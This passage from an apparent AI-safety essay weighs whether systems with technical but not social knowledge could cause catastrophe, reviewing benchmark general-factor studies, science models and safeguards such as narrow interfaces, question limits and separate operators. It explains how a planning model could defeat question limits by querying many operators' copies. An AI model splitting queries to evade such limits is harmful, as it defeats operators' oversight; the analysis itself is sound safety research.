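| Protein generation (*VibeProteinBench*) | 15.7% | 23.8% |

Tools helped most when they already contained the answer and less when the model had to decide what to make. Even with tools, the best model failed on more than three-quarters of the generation problems. Gao and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, which lowered both of the Claude agent's scores.

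The 80% sorting rate assumed in the ten-step example seems too low for choosing a tool and too high for using it correctly. *MCP-Flow* (2025) reports that a small model trained for the purpose picked the right tool 97 to 98% of the time, but only 65 to 69% of its requests passed the strictest check, which also covers the inputs. If a faulty request always fails and the scaffold never retries, a ten-step plan with those rates would succeed only about 1 to 2% of the time, even if every correct request got a correct answer. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that expanding a scientific library from 100 to 500 tools sometimes reduced accuracy, because near-identical tools crowded out the right one.

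### Joining systems in good faith

People already connect general assistants to science models, for good reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic released an app in which scientists talk to a general coordinating agent. According to *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), this agent can call on specialist agents and on science models such as Evo 2, which was trained on DNA. Another agent checks citations and calculations, and the app asks for permission before it accesses new resources.

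The Virtual Lab, a research project, goes further in dividing the work. One language-model agent acts as the lead scientist, others act as an immunologist, a biologist and a machine-learning expert, and another criticises their reasoning. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* reports that the agents used three protein programs to design 92 nanobodies, small proteins that can bind to a virus. In laboratory tests, some bound to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus.

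Agents can also find tools without a person choosing them. The test environment in *TheMCPCompany* (2025) contains more than 18,000 tools, too many for a model to read about at once. The agent describes what it needs, and a search function returns the closest matches. Gao and colleagues' platform can also write new tools from a description, although an expert must review each one before it is added to the library.

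A search function of this kind could help the technical-only system when an objection that no form covers blocks a purchase. The system could paste the letter of refusal into the search box and call whatever came back, perhaps an agent that negotiates with officials, without knowing what a refusal is. This is speculative, because somebody would have to have built and listed such an agent, and the search would have to match the letter's wording to the agent's description.

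In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear as a patchwork of agents with complementary skills. The agents would pass tasks to each other through shared protocols, perhaps with no central coordinator, and people might not immediately notice that the group had become so capable. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, another analyses trends, and a coordinating agent writes the summary. They present the patchwork as a hypothesis about a future network.

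All the planning models in these examples and tests are general models that already know a good deal about both science and people. None of the tests joins a technical-only system to a strategic-only one. The evidence shows that people readily build connections between systems and that general models can use them, but a pair of truly restricted systems would probably use them less well.

Such a pair could still cause harm unintentionally, much like the seller who believed his new material was harmless. Suppose the science model supplies a filter material that slowly releases a poison, and the planning model persuades 300 cities to install it. The science model could have predicted the poison but had no information that people would drink the water, while the planning model had that information but nothing to indicate that the material was dangerous. Joining the systems let them act on a large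 scale but gave neither the knowledge to foresee the result.

### Narrow interfaces, limited questions and separate operators

Restricting the connection might prevent this. The science model could accept only one kind of input and return only one kind of output, and its owner could limit the number of questions. Different companies could also operate the two models, so that no single party controls both.

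Narrow interfaces cause trouble for language models. Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, connected several models to Rosetta, a protein-design program with an unusual input format. The models knew general facts about the program but regularly failed to write instructions that did what they intended. In one case, a model reasoned that the design should contain at most five of a certain amino acid, then wrote settings that rewarded having more. Longer explanations of the format barely helped, and the models often failed to notice their mistakes.

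The team then wrote a simpler format and a program to translate it. With this adapter, the agent performed about as well as specialised design models and protocols written by human experts, as measured by computer simulations. An awkward interface is therefore a barrier only until someone builds an adapter, which scientists have good reason to do.

An interface that somebody designs as a safeguard could be harder to get around, but its value depends on what it lets out. Suppose that one of 1,000 candidate materials works. The number of questions needed to find it varies greatly:

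| What the science model answers | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| "Which material works?" | 1 |
| "Is the one that works in this half of the list?" | 10, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| "Does this particular material work?" | about 500 on average |

An interface that returns finished designs gives the planning model the science model's most useful output, even though it doesn't share the underlying knowledge. If the interface only evaluates one material at a time and the owner allows 50 questions, the planning model has a 5% chance of finding the right one. These limits offer real protection, but they obstruct a chemist looking for a good filter just as much, so the owner has a commercial reason to loosen them.

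Having separate operators can also weaken question limits. If 20 companies each run a copy of the science model and each allow 50 questions, a planning model that uses all of them can test all 1,000 materials. The companies can prevent this only if they compare records. Separate ownership also does little to hinder agents from calling the models, since Gao and colleagues' platform lets owners keep a model on a private server while agents call it in the same format as any other tool.

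Separate operators have the advantage that each can refuse. In Cai and colleagues' test, refusals stopped seven models at every step, but developers had evident reasons to block that task. An operator asked about the strength of a filter material sees no reason to refuse, and the operator of the planning model sees only letters to city officials about clean water.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a stronger separation for markets in which agents trade with each other. They would keep such a market apart from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, let agents reach outside data only through approved gateways, and have people verify outputs before they affect the real world. These measures would restrict what a joint system can do even if it combined strategic and technical knowledge. However, they depend on people recognising bad outputs, which is hard when the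 output is a material whose toxic effects take years to appear.

Even if no program connects the two systems, the same people may use both. An engineer who asks a chemistry model for a material, then asks a chatbot how to present it to the city council, is passing information between the systems as a scaffold would. She is much slower than a program and may notice things it would miss, but she also chooses the questions and may not think to ask whether the material is poisonous.

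## Whether the two kinds of knowledge come together in real models

The leading general models can help an engineer both develop a new material and write a persuasive letter to the city council. The technical-only system may therefore be a poor guide to real ones. If no highly capable system combines deep technical knowledge with near-total ignorance of people, developers could do little with the claim that such a system could not cause a catastrophe, even if the claim is true.

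One claim is that technical and strategic knowledge occur together because companies train models on text about every subject, for customers who want help with everything. A stronger claim is that the two are inseparable, so that no training method could produce much of one without the other. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, draws a similar distinction between a "contingent" and a "deep" world. In the contingent world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers ask for them. In the deep world, a single ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. A developer could therefore leave out psychology only in the contingent world.

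### How researchers extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying quantity, g, to explain it. Researchers now look for a similar general factor in language models. Each model takes the place of a person, and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) takes the place of a mental test. The usual method has five steps:

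1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with different units count equally.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component.
5. Repeat the calculation on random data of the same shape, to see how large a component chance would produce.

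With K benchmarks the total variance is K. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would account for a share of

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79. The formula gives a share of (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or about 81%, and Zhu measured 79.4%. With no correlation, the share would be 1/12, or about 8%. Shares from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the number of benchmarks as well as how well the benchmarks agree. With an average correlation of 0.6, the share is 70% for four benchmarks and 61% for 39.

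A large first component means that scores rise and fall together, but it doesn't explain why. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a real capacity that causes the pattern. Epoch AI makes the same point, noting that benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both of the worlds it describes.

### One factor in most studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, an early analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors. Most later studies have found one dominant factor. These include *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) and three from 2026: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Krakauer's paper, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*,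 Kearns's master's thesis at Oxford.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Share held by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of variance |
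| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | drawn from a set of 39 | about half of variance |

Shared variance excludes variation specific to a single test. Some of Zhu's 96 "models" are the same model at different reasoning settings. For comparison, Krakauer puts the share in human mental tests at 40 to 60%.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's score on a maths test therefore predicts its programming score almost as well as it predicts its score on another maths test.

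### Size and age raise every score

Larger language models with more training data do better at nearly everything, so strategic and technical knowledge can increase together without either requiring the other. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies similarly increase together because both grow with age.

If technical skill and strategic skill each have a correlation of 0.8 with model size, and nothing else connects them, the correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A researcher who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor, but a developer could still train a large model in one skill and not the other.

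Kearns tried to remove the effect of size. The average correlation between his 19 tasks was also 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he subtracted the part of each score that a model's size predicts, so size accounts for some of the pattern but much of it remains. He also concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, because no single factor dominates in the statistical model he prefers. This is less convincing because that model also measures scores on a different scale, and the dominant factor disappeared when he used the new scale without any information about size. In Zhu's data, however, a similar change of scale raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

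Companies mostly do not publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share of shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty ranges from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. Epoch AI also warns that models released years apart, such as GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, will rank in the same order on almost any test.

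The correlation that remains after these adjustments isn't evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are inseparable either, because models have other things in common. Krakauer mentions that they learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers train them with known benchmarks in mind. Nearly all the language models in these studies were also trained on an enormous amount of text about people, so comparing them cannot show how a model trained on no such text would do at engineering.

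### Tests of social understanding

The benchmarks in these studies mostly measure technical skill. Those with the largest weights in Epoch AI's first component are mainly tests of science, mathematics and programming, and none measures persuasion or knowledge of institutions. A general factor in such data is good evidence that a model strong in physics is also strong in programming, but much weaker evidence about whether it can persuade people or understands institutions.

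A few tests cover the social side. *EQ-Bench* (2023) asks 60 questions about emotions in written dialogues, and models' scores on it correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The comparison covered a wide range of models, so differences in size could explain much of the correlation. Recognising emotions in dialogue is also only a small part of strategic knowledge.

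*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) avoids some of these problems. It rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and knowledge areas, on scales that start at 0. It estimates a model's abilities from that model's own answers, so the choice of other models cannot affect the result. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a toy that was moved while she was away may rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs may rate 4 for logic and 0 for modelling minds. Although the two kinds of question are easy to separate, the two abilities seem to improve together. Models designed to reason step by step did better at modelling minds as well as at logic and mathematics. That is some evidence for the deep world, but those models probably differ from earlier ones in other ways too.

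One of Zhu's results hints at the opposite. When Zhu sorted the 12 benchmarks into groups, τ²-Bench, in which the model deals with a simulated customer, stood apart from the others, though it still correlated positively with all of them.

### Where general models are uneven

After accounting for the first component, Epoch AI found a second, only borderline significant, on which models scored highly if they were good at long computer tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and had not invested similarly in mathematics, so its models were not exceptional there. Epoch AI regards this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It finds stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data, which they would hardly need if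 progress in one area spread to all the others.

Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a difficult test of general knowledge. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to specialise in reasoning. The later group contains only four models, so the drop may be due to chance. Zhu's larger sample, from July 2026, shows no such drop. There, the average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation on a test of professional or agentic work, and three factors explained 81%.

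These profiles are uneven within technical work or between technical work and office tasks. None comes close to a model that can design turbines but doesn't know what an inspector is.

### From formal provers to general models

Mathematics shows how quickly general systems can take over from specialised ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets school students six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the systems then worked for two to three days.

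A year later the company used a version of Gemini, its general model. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, scoring 35 points within the 4.5 hours that students get. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that OpenAI's model earned the same score.

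In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, each announced a perfect olympiad score of 42, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). An investor then tested four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 for each. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that olympiad officials graded only the two Chinese entries, while AI agents graded the other four.

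The general models needed specific help to gain this skill. Luong and Lockhart write that the 2025 version of Gemini was given extra training on mathematical problems and proofs, a collection of good solutions to consult, and some hints about how to approach olympiad questions. Google DeepMind also continues to develop its formal systems. The shift is therefore compatible with the contingent world. But it shows that adding mathematics to a general model can work better than building a separate mathematical system, and a company that makes this choice gets a model with both mathematical skill and broad knowledge.

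Dangerous technical skills can arise the same way. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had not specifically trained the model to find and exploit software flaws, and attributed the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders cannot check this account of the training, and breaking software is closely related to writing it, so the model's skills did not have to generalize far. But the case suggests that a developer cannot infer a model's abilities from a list of what it set out to teach.

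### Narrow models that do strong science

The best evidence that the two kinds of knowledge can be separated comes from science models that have learned no human language. Shah cited AlphaFold as an example of strong science without knowledge of people. It learned from amino-acid sequences and structures already determined in laboratories, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Evo 2 learned by predicting the next letter in trillions of letters of DNA. Its developers reported that it could sort variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, into harmful and harmless ones with over 90% accuracy, without being trained for that task.

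These models have deep technical knowledge but no strategic knowledge, not even that patients exist. So a system can have technical knowledge of a single subject without strategic knowledge. AlphaGo had already shown that a system could be superhuman at Go and useless for anything else.

Narrow models such as AlphaFold and Evo 2 lack breadth and cannot organise work. AlphaFold cannot choose its own questions or plan experiments. Evo 2 cannot take a request in English, because it processes only DNA sequences, and it contains no information about the steel in a fermentation tank. No collection of narrow models amounts to the technical-only system unless something else chooses the questions and combines the answers. At present, a scientist or a general language model does this.

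Someone who believes the two kinds of knowledge are inseparable can therefore fall back on a narrower claim, that broad scientific problem-solving requires knowledge of people. This claim has some support, because most technical knowledge exists as text that people wrote for each other, and judging a solution often depends on knowing what people want from it. However, filtering a branch of biology out of small models' training text left their other abilities intact. This suggests that subjects are fairly separable during training, but it doesn't settle whether knowledge of people is separable too.

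### Models trained mainly on scientific text

A language model trained mostly on science might seem a good compromise, since it would have broad knowledge and accept requests in ordinary language. The best-known attempt is Galactica, which Meta released in November 2022. Its largest version had 120 billion parameters and was trained on about 106 billion tokens. Most came from some 48 million scientific papers, and much of the rest from textbooks, encyclopaedias and computer code. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days, following complaints that it produced convincing falsehoods.

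Scientific text contains a lot of information about people. Medical trials report how many patients refuse to take part, how many stop taking their pills and how many feel better on a placebo. Psychologists and economists run experiments on trust, bargaining and persuasion, including the studies of AI persuasion that measure which messages work. Investigations of engineering accidents record what inspectors overlooked and why managers ignored warnings. Computer scientists describe how companies train, test and monitor language models, and a system could learn much of what it needs for situational awareness from their papers. Even papers on subjects such as crystals may name their funders and mention experiments that reviewers requested.

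If only 1% of Galactica's training text was about how people behave, that would be about a billion tokens, or roughly 8,000 books of 100,000 words each. Training on that much text would teach a model patterns in human judgement, though it would provide little practice at conversation and few current facts about particular people. The model would be weaker at strategy than a general model of the same size, but it would have more than "almost no strategic knowledge".

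A developer could train a model only on physics, chemistry and mathematics texts, with the acknowledgements removed. The model would then have less text to learn from and would be harder to talk to, which is presumably one reason why companies tend to start with a general model instead. For example, the research organisation FutureHouse made ether0, a chemistry model released in 2025, by giving a general model from the French company Mistral extra training in chemistry. ether0 therefore started with whatever Mistral's model knew about people.

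### A condition that few systems meet

The evidence that the two kinds of knowledge usually come together is much stronger than the evidence that they are inseparable. General models with deep technical knowledge also contain a great deal of knowledge about people, and their makers have commercial reasons to keep it there. Narrow science models contain no knowledge about people, but they are not broad enough to be the technical-only system. No published system is broad and able to plan but lacks knowledge about people. STEM AI would be such a system, but it is still only a proposal, and Shah would bet against it being the best way to build a general scientist.

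So the condition in the claim is rarely met, though the claim may still be true. Suppose that it is certainly true and that 2% of the most capable systems have almost no strategic knowledge. The claim would then be a good reason to trust those 2% not to cause an autonomous catastrophe, but no reason to trust the other 98%. A company that sells a general model cannot use the claim to argue that its model is safe, even if users rarely ask it about politics.

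Systems with only strategic knowledge are about as rare, since a chatbot that understands people has usually learned from general text and picked up chemistry and programming from it too. But a partial version is easier to build, because a developer can filter out one dangerous technical subject and keep nearly all of the training text.

The claim that a catastrophe requires both kinds of knowledge is also hard to test on real events, because general models usually have both. If such a model contributed to a catastrophe, its having both would be no evidence that it needed both. Investigators would have to trace how the harm happened, step by step, and find out whether any step depended on what the model knew about people.
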